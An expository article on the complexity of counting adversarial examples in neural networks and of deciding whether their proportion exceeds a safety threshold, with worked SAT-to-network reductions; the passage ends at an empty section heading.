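# Counting adversarial examples and testing their proportion: #P-hardness, PP-completeness and safety thresholds

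## What does it mean to count adversarial examples?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A slight change to the input can change the label, even when a person would see no difference. An input that gets a wrong label because of such a change is called an adversarial example. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove, not only test, how a network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Most work in the field is about whether any input in the set makes the network fail. A smaller group of researchers, most of them writing since 2019, want to know how many inputs fail, or whether the proportion that fail exceeds a fixed limit.

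Both quantitative questions are hard. Computing the exact number of adversarial examples is #P-hard, and deciding whether their share exceeds the limit is PP-complete. #P ("sharp P") and PP are two of the classes theorists use to sort computational problems by difficulty.

The *input region* is the finite set of inputs being examined, usually every allowed perturbation of one reference input. The perturbations are small enough that every input in the region ought to get the reference input's correct label. An *adversarial example* is any input in the region that the network labels wrongly, whether the perturbation comes from an attacker or from something like a raindrop on a camera lens. The *count*, m, is the number of adversarial examples in the region, and the *proportion*, p = m/N, is the count divided by the size of the region, N. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues,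 2023) calls this proportion the violation rate. The *threshold*, θ, is the largest tolerable proportion, and the *threshold question* is whether p > θ.

Conventions differ on whether a network passes when its failing share equals the threshold. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls the threshold ε and accepts a network only if its failing share is strictly below ε, so a share of exactly ε fails.

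### A network with eight inputs

A very small network is enough to make all of this concrete. It starts from the logical formula

(x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x2 OR x3),

in which each variable is 1 for true or 0 for false. Each bracket is a clause, the items inside it (a variable or a negated variable) are literals, and a formula built from such clauses joined by AND is a CNF formula, short for conjunctive normal form. An assignment of values to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true.

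The network needs only additions and one non-linear operation, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Engineers call a unit that does this a ReLU, and most modern networks contain a great many. The two clauses become

y1 = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x1 + x2))

y2 = 1 − max(0, 1 − ((1 − x2) + x3)).

If at least one literal in a clause is true, the literals sum to 1 or more, so the max term is 0 and the clause value is 1. If every literal is false, the sum is 0, so the max term is 1 and the clause value is 0. So y1 + y2 is the number of true clauses. The network outputs the wrong label when y1 + y2 is above 1.5, which happens only when both clauses are true.

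The clause units come from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Huang and colleagues added a cut-off 0.5 below the number of clauses and used the all-zero input as the reference. Their version gives satisfying assignments the correct label. Swapping the labels makes the adversarial examples exactly the satisfying assignments, which is easier to follow.

With 000 as the reference input and a perturbation that may flip any of the three values, the region holds eight inputs.

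| Input (x1 x2 x3) | y1 | y2 | y1 + y2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (reference) | 0 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 2 | wrong |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | wrong |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | wrong |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 2 | wrong |

Finding one adversarial example, such as 100, is enough to show that any exist. Counting them all gives four, so the proportion p is exactly one half. This exceeds the threshold θ if θ is 0.4, but not if θ is 0.5.

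A network built in the same way from the formula x1 AND x2 AND x3 fails only on 111. The existence question has the same answer for this network and the previous one, although the previous network fails four times as often. The count distinguishes them, as does a threshold of 0.25, but both pass at a threshold of 0.6. A verifier that only reports whether a failure exists cannot rank two networks that both have one, which Marzari and colleagues give as a main reason for counting. Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, examined on a grid with steps of 0.01. The answer to the existence question is just "yes", whereas the count is 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, or 87.7 percent.

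Anyone who knows the count m can answer the other two questions, since a failure exists when m > 0 and the threshold question is whether m > θN. The existence question is the threshold question with θ = 0.

### Why the region must be finite

Adversarial examples can be counted only if there are finitely many of them, and on a digital machine there always are. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) define a fixed-point number with b bits, f of them for the fractional part, as n/2^f, where n is a whole number from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. This gives 2^b values, or 256 for eight bits. Marzari and colleagues also rely on machine numbers being finite when they treat input spaces as discrete, at the finest resolution the machine can represent.

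A finite region can still contain a huge number of images. An image in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if each pixel can only keep its brightness or move one step in one direction, the region contains 2^784 images, or about 10^236.

Many proofs and verification tools nevertheless treat inputs as real numbers, which makes the count uninformative. Huang and colleagues show that if a continuous network gives some input a wrong label by a clear margin, it also gives that label to every input in a small neighbourhood, so one failure implies infinitely many. Their definition therefore uses the number of inputs for countable input spaces and volume for real-valued ones. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise takes the "number" of violations in a continuous space to be the portion of the space that violates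 the property.

The two measures can give different proportions for the same network. Suppose the three inputs of the example range over all real values from 0 to 1, with the cut-off still at 1.5. For a fixed x2 = b of at most one half, the failing share of the remaining square is 1/2 + b − b²/2, and the share for 1 − b is the same. Integrating over b from 0 to 1 gives a failing volume of 17/24, about 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for the eight digital inputs. Only the region has changed, so a proportion means very little unless its region is also given.

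### The classes, on the same example

Complexity theory compares problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the problem's description. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer fast, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n (such as n² or n³, but not 2^n). "Does the network mislabel 011?" is in P, because one pass through the network gives the answer.

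*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a fast algorithm can check. "Does the network mislabel anything in the region?" is such a question, and the evidence is an input that the network mislabels. For example, given 011, a checker computes y1 + y2 = 2 and compares it with 1.5. Finding the evidence may take far longer than checking it, and a "no" may have no such evidence.

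A problem in *#P* uses the same checker, but it is a function whose value is the number of pieces of evidence that the checker accepts, which is 4 in the example. Because PP contains yes-or-no questions rather than counting functions, neither class can be a subset of the other, and comparing their difficulty requires an additional tool.

*PP* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast randomised algorithm answers correctly with probability above one half, by however small a margin. One such question is whether more than half of the eight inputs fail. One time in ten, the algorithm answers "no" without running the network. Otherwise it runs the network on a random input and answers "yes" if the label is wrong and "no" if it is right. The example has four failures, so the right answer is "no", and the algorithm gives it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. For a network with five failures,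 the right answer is "yes", and the algorithm gives it with probability 0.9 × 5/8, or about 0.56. Without the automatic "no" answers, the algorithm would be right with probability exactly one half when four inputs fail, and PP requires more than one half.

*BPP* has the same form but requires a probability of at least two thirds. This difference matters when the probability is very close to one half. Running a randomised algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes it more reliable, and a few dozen runs lift 0.55 past two thirds. But twenty 0/1 inputs have about a million combinations, and the narrowest majority exceeds half of them by just one. The advantage over a coin toss can then fall below one in a million, and reaching two thirds takes tens of billions of runs, far more work than checking every combination. Theorists take BPP as the measure of what randomised algorithms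 can do efficiently because it rules out advantages that shrink this quickly, which PP allows.

A *reduction* is a fast translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second also solves the first. Turning the formula into a network is a reduction because the formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the network has an adversarial example. This reduction is also *count-preserving*, since the formula and the network have the same number of solutions, in this case four. The proof that exact counting is hard depends on that property. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

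Unlike classes can be compared using an *oracle*, an imagined subroutine that answers one kind of question in a single step. Suppose an oracle can tell whether a given part of the region contains an adversarial example. It answers "yes" for the whole region, and "yes" again when x1 is fixed at 0. When x2 is also fixed at 0 it answers "no", so x2 must be 1. It answers "no" again for x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, so 011 is adversarial. This search took four calls, and with n input variables it takes n + 1. Finding an adversarial example is therefore not much harder than knowing whether one exists.

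### How hard it is to find one failure

That last fact would be more useful if the existence question were easy, but Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They used a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a CNF formula with three literals per clause. The claim was right, but the proof had two gaps, both caused by real-valued inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

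To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a failing input and checking it, but a real number can need arbitrarily many digits, and they gave no bound on the length of the guess. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU passes its value on or returns zero. Once those choices are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a failing input, or rule one out for that set of choices, in polynomial time.

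The other gap was in the reduction, which has to keep the inputs at or close to 0 or 1. In the example, the input (½, ½, ½) gives y1 = y2 = 1 and so the wrong label, but it corresponds to no assignment of true and false. With three literals per clause, the all-halves input makes every clause value 1, even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added a unit that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε (unrelated to the threshold) and required the result to be between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε gives 0 and so is not excluded; nor is any other x between 0 and 1. Their replacement, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, equals zero only at 0 and 1. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, solves the same problem with a network on which no real-valued input scores higher than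 the 0/1 input it rounds to.

Neither difficulty arises when the region contains only 0/1 inputs, because the evidence is a short string of bits and there are no halves to exclude. Alsmann and colleagues confirm that the existence question stays NP-complete when the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, as every deployed network does. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

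All of these results concern the worst case as the problem grows. A region of eight inputs can be checked one by one, but each further variable in the formula doubles the region while adding only a little to the network, and at 300 variables the region has about 2 × 10^90 inputs. NP-completeness means that no algorithm handles every such network in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which few theorists expect, but it does not establish how many networks are that difficult. A network with 300 ReLUs could in principle require a solver to check 2^300 separate cases. Katz and colleagues' software still proved several properties of 45 prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, because its search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

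Adding a little random noise to a network's weights probably does not make it easy to decide whether an adversarial example exists. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that if some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on every network after such noise, then every problem in NP would be in BPP, which most theorists doubt. The difficulty therefore probably does not depend on exactly tuned weights. However, the theorem starts from a network that an adversary has chosen, and the paper does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

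## Why is the exact number so hard to compute?

Leslie Valiant proved in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (1979) that counting the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula is #P-complete, even when no clause has more than three literals. Any such formula can be translated into a network with as many adversarial examples as the formula has satisfying assignments, so counting adversarial examples is at least as hard.

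Counting satisfying assignments is hard because a formula can describe the run of any fast checker. The formula represents the checker as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a variable for each gate. For a gate g that computes a AND b, the clauses (NOT g OR a), (NOT g OR b) and (g OR NOT a OR NOT b) force g to equal a AND b. A final clause requires the output gate to be 1. Each piece of evidence fixes the values of all the gates, so it extends to exactly one satisfying assignment if the checker accepts it and to none otherwise. The number of satisfying assignments therefore equals the number of pieces of evidence that the checker accepts, and every function in #P is a count of this kind.

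Valiant also showed that counting stays #P-complete when every clause has only two literals, like those of the example formula. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a satisfying assignment for such a formula or show that there is none, so counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. A count-preserving reduction from three-literal to two-literal formulas would also preserve whether a satisfying assignment exists, so there can be no such reduction unless P equals NP. Valiant's proof uses a looser kind of reduction, which calls a counting oracle several times and computes the count from the answers. Theorists also accept this kind of reduction as proof of #P-hardness.

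### From a formula to a network

Marzari and colleagues transfer the count to networks using three building blocks from Katz and colleagues' NP-hardness proof. A "not" block turns x into 1 − x, which needs no ReLU. The clause block is the unit that computed y1 and y2 in the eight-input network. An output block adds up the clause values and compares the total with k, the number of clauses. One more ReLU, max(0, total − (k − 1)), turns that comparison into a unit that fires (has a value above zero) only when every clause is true.

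For the example formula, (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x2 OR x3), the arithmetic collapses to three ReLUs:

h1 = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x3)

output = max(0, 1 − h1 − h2).

Each hidden unit fires when its clause is false. Of the eight inputs, h1 fires on 000 and 001, and h2 fires on 010 and 110. The output unit fires on the other four, 011, 100, 101 and 111, which are both the adversarial examples and the satisfying assignments. Each satisfying assignment matches exactly one adversarial example because the network's input is the assignment, with no extra bits that could make several inputs correspond to the same assignment.

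The same holds for any formula. With n variables and k clauses, the network has n inputs, k hidden ReLUs and one output ReLU. If no clause repeats a literal, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and every bias is a whole number from −2 to 1.

Adversarial examples are defined relative to a correctly labelled reference input, so the construction must also provide one. The all-zero input gets the correct label in the example, but it would get the wrong one if it satisfied the formula, as it does for (x1 OR NOT x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x3). This can be fixed by picking one clause and making all its literals false. Here x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 falsify the first clause, whatever x3 is, so 010 is a correctly labelled input. Swapping x2 and NOT x2 throughout turns it into the all-zero input and gives the formula (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x3). The swap only relabels the assignments, so both formulas have four satisfying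 assignments. The only clauses that cannot be made false are those containing a variable and its negation. They are always true, so they can be dropped beforehand. If no clauses are left, the count is 2^n.

### The 2023 theorem

Marzari and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that counting the inputs on which a network violates a given property is #P-complete. For them, a property is a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, with no reference input, so their proof does not need the renaming step.

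Completeness also requires the count to belong to #P, which is easy to show for a finite input region. The checker from the existence question, which runs the network once on a proposed input, only has to confirm as well that the input lies in the region. It then accepts exactly m strings of bits, provided that each input has only one spelling. (Floating-point arithmetic has both +0 and −0, for example, and a careless checker would count an input containing a zero twice.)

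The known NP-completeness of the existence question does not prove that counting is #P-complete because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not necessarily #P-complete. A translation used to prove NP-hardness must preserve whether a solution exists, but it may change the number of solutions. Suppose the translation adds an input z and a clause (x1 OR NOT z) to the example. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is. But the three satisfying assignments with x1 = 1 now count twice, since z can be either value, while 011 counts once. The total is seven instead of four, and the original count cannot be recovered from the total alone. Marzari and colleagues therefore had to check that Katz and colleagues' construction matches satisfying assignments to violations one to one.

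That match depends on the inputs being 0 or 1, which the proof assumes "for simplicity". The appendix also claims that only inputs made up of 0s and 1s can produce the full output value, but this is false if fractional inputs are allowed. For example, if x1 and x2 can each be 0, ½ or 1, the clause x1 OR x2 reaches its full value on six of the nine possible inputs, including (½, ½), but only three true/false assignments satisfy it. The theorem still holds because a general counting program must also handle regions where every input is 0 or 1.

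Extending the proof to finer grids takes more than the change of step size that the appendix suggests. One repair reuses Sälzer and Lange's replacement term, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and negative in between. Adding this term to the total of the clause values, once for each input, makes the total reach k only if every clause is true and every input is 0 or 1. The count is then right on any grid from 0 to 1 that includes both ends. Wurm's network gives the right answer only to whether any failure exists. For the clause x1 OR x2, it gives the input (0.75, 0.75) the same full score as (1, 1), so a finer grid again adds failures that match no assignment.

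### One neuron is enough

Counting adversarial examples exactly is #P-hard even for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron has 0/1 inputs and positive whole-number weights, and fires when the weighted sum reaches a cut-off above zero. If firing is the wrong label, the all-zero reference input is classified correctly. If any input makes the neuron fire, the all-ones input does too, so adding up the weights is enough to tell whether an adversarial example exists. But counting the inputs that make it fire is a knapsack counting problem, which asks how many ways there are to choose items from a list so that their total weight reaches a limit. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved that such counting is #P-complete for single neurons.

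For the example formula, each variable gets two items, one for true and one for false, and each clause gets a spare item. The first three digits of a weight mark the variable, and the last two mark the clauses that the chosen value makes true.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| x1 true | 10010 |
| x1 false | 10000 |
| x2 true | 01010 |
| x2 false | 01001 |
| x3 true | 00101 |
| x3 false | 00100 |
| spare for clause 1 | 00010 |
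| spare for clause 2 | 00001 |

No column of digits adds up to more than 3, so nothing carries over and each digit of the total can be checked separately. If a selection weighs exactly 11122, the leading 111 means that it includes one item per variable, which is an assignment. Each clause digit must reach 2, and the spare item supplies only 1, so at least one literal in the clause must be true. If exactly one is true, the selection must include the spare item, and if both are true, it must leave the spare item out. Each satisfying assignment therefore corresponds to exactly one selection of this weight.

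A single neuron cannot test whether its weighted sum equals a target, but subtracting two counts gives the number of inputs for which it does. With these eight weights and a cut-off of 11122, the neuron fires on 121 of its 256 inputs. With a cut-off of 11123, it fires on 117. So four inputs have a sum of exactly 11122, one for each satisfying assignment. Clauses with three literals work the same way, with two spare items, worth 1 and 2, and a target digit of 4. A fast program for counting the inputs that fire one neuron would therefore let us count the satisfying assignments of any formula in two calls.

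The single-neuron result depends on long weights, with a digit for every variable and every clause. With short weights, counting is easy, because a program can go through the inputs one at a time and record how many ways there are to reach each possible sum. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and weights from 0 to 255 has at most 255,001 possible sums, which fit in a small table. So the single-neuron result does not show that counting is hard for an 8-bit neuron. The clause network has no such shortcut in general, even though its weights are all 1, −1 or 0.

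### One input and three neurons per layer

Networks can also be small in width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The clause network's width grows with the number of clauses, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves #P-completeness at width 3, for networks with one input and many layers.

The single input has to encode a whole assignment, so Bournez and colleagues write the assignment as a base-4 number between 0 and 1, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment 011 becomes the digits 3, 1, 1, which represent 3/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 53/64. The eight assignments of the example become eight separate points from 21/64 to 63/64.

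In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output can rise from 1 to 3 across the gap between these ranges. Ordinary binary would not work because the leading digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. After reading the leading digit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts that digit, which brings the next digit to the front. For 53/64 this gives 212/64 − 3 = 5/16, whose digits are 1, 1.

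A second number, p, tracks the clauses and starts at 0. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p with 3/4 + p/4. It then reads the digits in turn and subtracts 3/4 from p at the first true literal. The network moves each digit to the back of the input number after reading it, so the input is intact for the next clause. On input 011, both clauses are true and p ends at 0. On input 000, the first clause is false, which leaves p at 3/4. The second clause is true, so p rises to 15/16 and then falls to 3/16. The final p is 0 only when every clause is true, so the encoded inputs with output 0 match the satisfying assignments one to one. The same construction also proves a theorem about majorities.

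This theorem assumes exact arithmetic on rational numbers. Each variable takes two bits of the input, so a 64-bit number holds 32 variables, and the problem can keep getting harder only if the precision also grows. The problem is easy at width 1 because the function only rises or only falls, so the inputs with output 0 form a single interval. Counting the encoded points in an interval takes one pass through the digits of its endpoints. Bournez and colleagues leave even the existence question open for width 2.

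Bournez and colleagues also leave open whether the counting theorem extends from the encoded inputs to all real inputs between 0 and 1. Their existence result does extend, at width 4, using a filter that turns badly formed inputs into valid codes. But the filter can send two inputs to the same code. For example, 3/4, with digits 3, 0, 0, becomes 53/64, which is already the code for 011. Failures may therefore not match assignments one to one, and they say a counting proof would require a filter that never merges two inputs.

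### Real-valued inputs

When several inputs range over the real numbers, volume replaces the count, and it is no easier to compute exactly. Dyer and Frieze proved in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (1988) that computing the volume of a polytope, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions, is #P-hard. The problem remains #P-hard even when the polytope is the part of an n-dimensional cube on one side of a single flat cut. A single neuron makes such a cut when each of its n inputs ranges from 0 to 1.

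The link to counting is a formula for the volume of the part of the cube where the weighted sum is at most b. For positive weights a1, ..., an, it is

volume = Σ (−1)^|v| (b − a·v)^n / (n! × a1 × ... × an),

where the sum runs over the 0/1 corners v of the cube whose weighted sum a·v is at most b, and |v| is the number of 1s in v. For two inputs with weights of 1 and b = 1.5, three corners qualify and the volume is (1.5² − 0.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 0.875.

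The qualifying corners are the solutions of a knapsack problem, but those with an odd number of 1s have a minus sign in the volume formula. If the weights are whole numbers, the set of qualifying corners stays the same while b moves between two neighbouring whole numbers. In that range the volume is a polynomial in b, and the exact volumes at n + 1 different values of b determine its coefficients. The coefficient of b^n, multiplied by n! × a1 × ... × an, is the number of qualifying corners with an even number of 1s minus the number with an odd number of 1s.

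Adding the same large number to every weight solves the problem with signs. It orders the corners by how many 1s they have, so we can choose b to place the cut among the corners with exactly j 1s. Those corners all have the same sign, and the corners with fewer 1s contribute a known amount, which we can subtract. Repeating this for every j from 0 to n gives the full knapsack count from (n + 1)² volumes. A fast program for computing exact volumes would therefore let us count knapsack solutions quickly.

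Computing a volume is #P-hard but not #P-complete, because functions in #P return whole numbers and a volume can be a fraction, like the 17/24 of the example network. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the 2023 theorem for counts that it measures as portions of a continuous space, but the theorem's proof is about finite sets of inputs. The relevant result for these portions is the hardness of volume.

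### Which counting problems remain

In September 2026 Wurm classified security questions about networks and listed their counting versions as an open problem, saying that none had been studied. The questions include reachability (can some allowed input produce a given output?), equivalence (do two networks always agree?), non-interference (does a private part of the input ever affect the output?), monotonicity, counterfactual fairness and backdoor detection. Wurm expects the counting versions of the simpler questions to be #P-complete for ReLU networks.

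The claim is too broad for reachability. Marzari and colleagues settled the counting version on finite input sets in a 2023 theorem, which Wurm does not cite. Wurm's own problems use real-valued inputs and often have infinitely many solutions, so their counting versions would need a grid or a volume to be well defined. In October, Wurm co-wrote the width-3 theorem with Bournez, which concerns counting over a finite set of encoded inputs.

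On 0/1 inputs, the clause network also shows that two other cases on the list are hard. The inputs on which it disagrees with a network that always outputs 0 are exactly the satisfying assignments, so counting the inputs on which two networks disagree is #P-complete. For non-interference, we add a private bit b to the formula as a separate clause. Changing b then changes the output exactly when the public inputs satisfy the original formula, so counting the public inputs that leak the private bit is #P-hard.

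Counting backdoor triggers probably falls outside #P, because #P covers only solutions that a fast algorithm can check. A backdoor trigger is a change that makes the network give an attacker's chosen output on every input in some set, so checking one proposed trigger means checking all of those inputs. For networks with smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLUs, Wurm suggests that the appropriate counting class does not yet exist.

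## How hard is it to decide whether the proportion exceeds a threshold?

In 2021 Huang and colleagues proved that the threshold question is PP-complete for a property they call ε-weakened robustness. A network has this property at a reference input if more than a fraction 1 − θ of the inputs within a given radius get an acceptable label, that is, if p < θ. Some incorrect labels can count as acceptable. For example, a self-driving system might safely mistake a car for a truck, but not for a plane.

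The theorem covers countable input spaces, but its proof works only if the region is also finite, because it involves drawing inputs uniformly at random. The abstract Huang and colleagues published with the 2022 conference version includes the definition but not the theorem.

### A coin toss and one test

To show that the question belongs to PP, Huang and colleagues give a fast randomised algorithm that starts by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it runs the network on a random input from the region and answers "pass" if the label is acceptable and "fail" otherwise. On tails, it ignores the network and answers "pass" with probability θ − c, where c is a small positive number. Heads gives "pass" with probability 1 − p, so overall

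P("pass") = ½(1 − p) + ½(θ − c) = ½ + ½(θ − p − c).

If p is at or above θ, this probability is below one half, so the algorithm is more likely to answer "fail". If p is below θ by more than c, it is more likely to answer "pass". Without c, a network with p = θ would get each answer half the time. So the proof only has to show that p is never below θ by c or less.

Huang and colleagues set c to 1/|D|^(n+1), where n is the number of input variables and |D| is the number of values each can take. For the network with eight possible inputs, c is 1/16. Four of those inputs fail, so p equals the threshold when θ = 0.5, and the algorithm correctly answers "fail" with probability 0.531. For a network with three failures, it correctly answers "pass" with the same probability.

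The proof assumes that any share below θ is below it by at least 1/|D|^n, which is 1/8 here. This holds if θN is a whole number, because the count m is also a whole number, so any m below θN is below it by at least 1. But with θ = 0.4, θN is 3.2. Three failures give a share of 0.375, which is 0.025 below the threshold, and this gap is smaller than c, which is 0.0625. The algorithm should answer "pass", but it does so with probability below one half. The table gives the probability of "pass" in each case.

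| Failures out of 8 | θ = 0.5, c = 1/16 | θ = 0.4, c = 1/16 | θ = 0.4, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.544 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.481 (should be above ½) | 0.508 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 0.356 | 0.383 |

As the last column shows, a smaller c repairs the algorithm. A general value for c follows from the definition, which requires θ to be a binary number of fixed length. This means that θ = a/2^b for some whole numbers a and b, and so

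θ − p = (aN − 2^b m) / (2^b N).

The numerator is a whole number, so if the difference is positive, it is at least 1/(2^b N). If c is set to half of that, the algorithm answers correctly with probability above one half on every network. The algorithm can produce a probability this small with roughly b + log2 N coin tosses, so it is still fast and the theorem holds.

If a network exactly at the threshold passes, the question is whether p > θ, and a similar algorithm works. On tails it answers "yes" with probability 1 − θ − c, so the overall probability of "yes" is ½ + ½(p − θ − c). Both conventions therefore give a problem in PP.

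The region's shape does not matter either. If the algorithm cannot draw directly from the region, it can draw from a surrounding box and answer by a fair coin toss whenever the draw lands outside the region. This moves the probability closer to one half but never across it, which is enough because PP requires no minimum margin.

### From Majority-SAT to a network

The hardness proof starts from Majority-SAT, which asks whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a CNF formula. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, credit Gill and Simon with introducing the problem and the class PP in the 1970s, and with proving the problem PP-complete. Gill (1977), in *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines*, defined several classes of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time and compared the classes with NP.

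Majority-SAT is PP-hard because a formula can describe the run of a randomised algorithm. Once its coin tosses are fixed, the algorithm is an ordinary circuit. The gate-by-gate formula from the #P proof then has one satisfying assignment for each sequence of tosses that makes the algorithm answer "yes". But the formula also has a variable for every gate, so half of the toss sequences correspond to far fewer than half of the assignments.

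One extra variable corrects this. Suppose F has n variables and we want to know whether it has at least s satisfying assignments. Take a formula G on the same variables with exactly 2^n − s satisfying assignments, add a variable z, and form

(z OR F) AND (NOT z OR G).

The combined formula is true when z is 0 and F is true, or when z is 1 and G is true. Its number of satisfying assignments is therefore the number for F plus 2^n − s, out of 2^(n+1) possible assignments. This is at least half exactly when F has at least s satisfying assignments.

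Huang and colleagues use the same device to turn "at least half" into "more than half", because their definition requires a strict inequality. Their G is (x1 OR x2) AND ... AND (x1 OR xn). It has 2^(n−1) + 1 satisfying assignments, namely all 2^(n−1) with x1 = 1 and the one where x1 = 0 and every other variable is 1. The combined formula therefore has more than 2^n satisfying assignments exactly when F has at least 2^(n−1).

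The example formula, (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x2 OR x3), shows why the distinction matters. Four of its eight assignments satisfy it, so the answer is "yes" for "at least half" and "no" for "more than half". For three variables, G has five satisfying assignments, and the combined formula is

(z OR x1 OR x2) AND (z OR NOT x2 OR x3) AND (NOT z OR x1 OR x2) AND (NOT z OR x1 OR x3).

It has nine satisfying assignments out of 16, which is more than half. If F had only three satisfying assignments, the total would be eight, which is exactly half, and the answer would be "no".

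The last step turns the combined formula into a clause network. Huang and colleagues give satisfying assignments the acceptable label and set θ to one half, so the network passes exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. However, the closing sentence of the 2021 proof gives this condition as at least 2^(n−1) satisfying assignments. The example formula is a counterexample because it has 2^(n−1) = 4 satisfying assignments, but its network has a safe share of exactly one half and fails. Changing "at least" to "more than" corrects the sentence, and the extra variable provides the link to Majority-SAT.

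In their construction, the all-zero reference input may get the wrong label, which their definition permits. To start from a correctly labelled reference, we can swap the labels and rename variables as in the #P proof. The adversarial examples are then the satisfying assignments, so p > ½ exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

The question is just as hard at low thresholds as at one half, which would be very lenient for a safety standard. Adding nine new variables to the formula, each as a clause of its own, reduces the failing share from p to p/512, because only one in 512 settings of the new variables makes all nine clauses true. The new share exceeds 1/1024 exactly when p exceeds one half. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) constructs padding of this kind between any two fixed thresholds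 strictly between 0 and 1.

### Short clauses can make the majority question easy

Akmal and Williams proved that, for any fixed limit on clause length, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether at least half of the assignments satisfy a formula. The same is true of any other fixed rational share between 0 and 1. Satisfiability is already NP-complete with three literals per clause, and several authors had assumed that Majority-SAT would also stay hard under that restriction.

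The method is simplest for two-literal clauses. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 3/4, and clauses that share no variables are independent. If a greedy search finds three such clauses, at most (3/4)³, or 42 percent, of assignments satisfy the formula, so the answer is "no". If it finds at most two, every other clause contains at least one of their four or fewer variables. Each way of fixing those variables leaves only single-literal clauses, whose solutions are easy to count.

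In the example, both clauses contain x2, so the search stops after the clause x1 OR x2. Setting (x1, x2) to 01 or 11 forces x3 to be 1, while 10 leaves x3 free. This gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 satisfying assignments.

Longer clauses require a more elaborate argument. For clauses of three literals, the published analysis gives a linear running time with a constant factor above 10^118, although Akmal and Williams say they did not try to keep the constant small.

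Akmal and Williams show that the "more than half" question, by contrast, is in P for clauses of up to three literals but NP-complete from four literals on. The "at least half" question becomes PP-complete again if a single clause can have unlimited length, even when all the others have at most four literals. In a clause network, that long clause is one ReLU with many inputs, so limiting the number of inputs to almost every clause unit does not make the threshold question easy.

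### Why PP contains NP

A short construction explains the jump at four literals and also shows that PP contains NP. Suppose we add a new variable z to every clause of a formula F. When z is 1, every clause is satisfied regardless of the other variables, so exactly half of all assignments satisfy the new formula this way. When z is 0, the new formula reduces to F. More than half of all assignments therefore satisfy the new formula exactly when F has at least one satisfying assignment. In the example, the total is 8 + 4 = 12 out of 16, whereas an unsatisfiable formula with three variables would give exactly 8.

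Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and therefore to a strict majority question, which is in PP. If F has three literals per clause, the new formula has four, so deciding whether more than half of the assignments satisfy a formula becomes NP-hard at that clause length. At least half of the assignments always satisfy the new formula, so the "at least half" question can't be used to tell whether F is satisfiable.

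An algorithm that is right with probability ½ + 2^(−n) meets the definition of PP but is useless for large n. Getting a reliable answer by majority vote would take on the order of 4^n runs, whereas there are only 2^n assignments to check.

### Threshold questions inside a search

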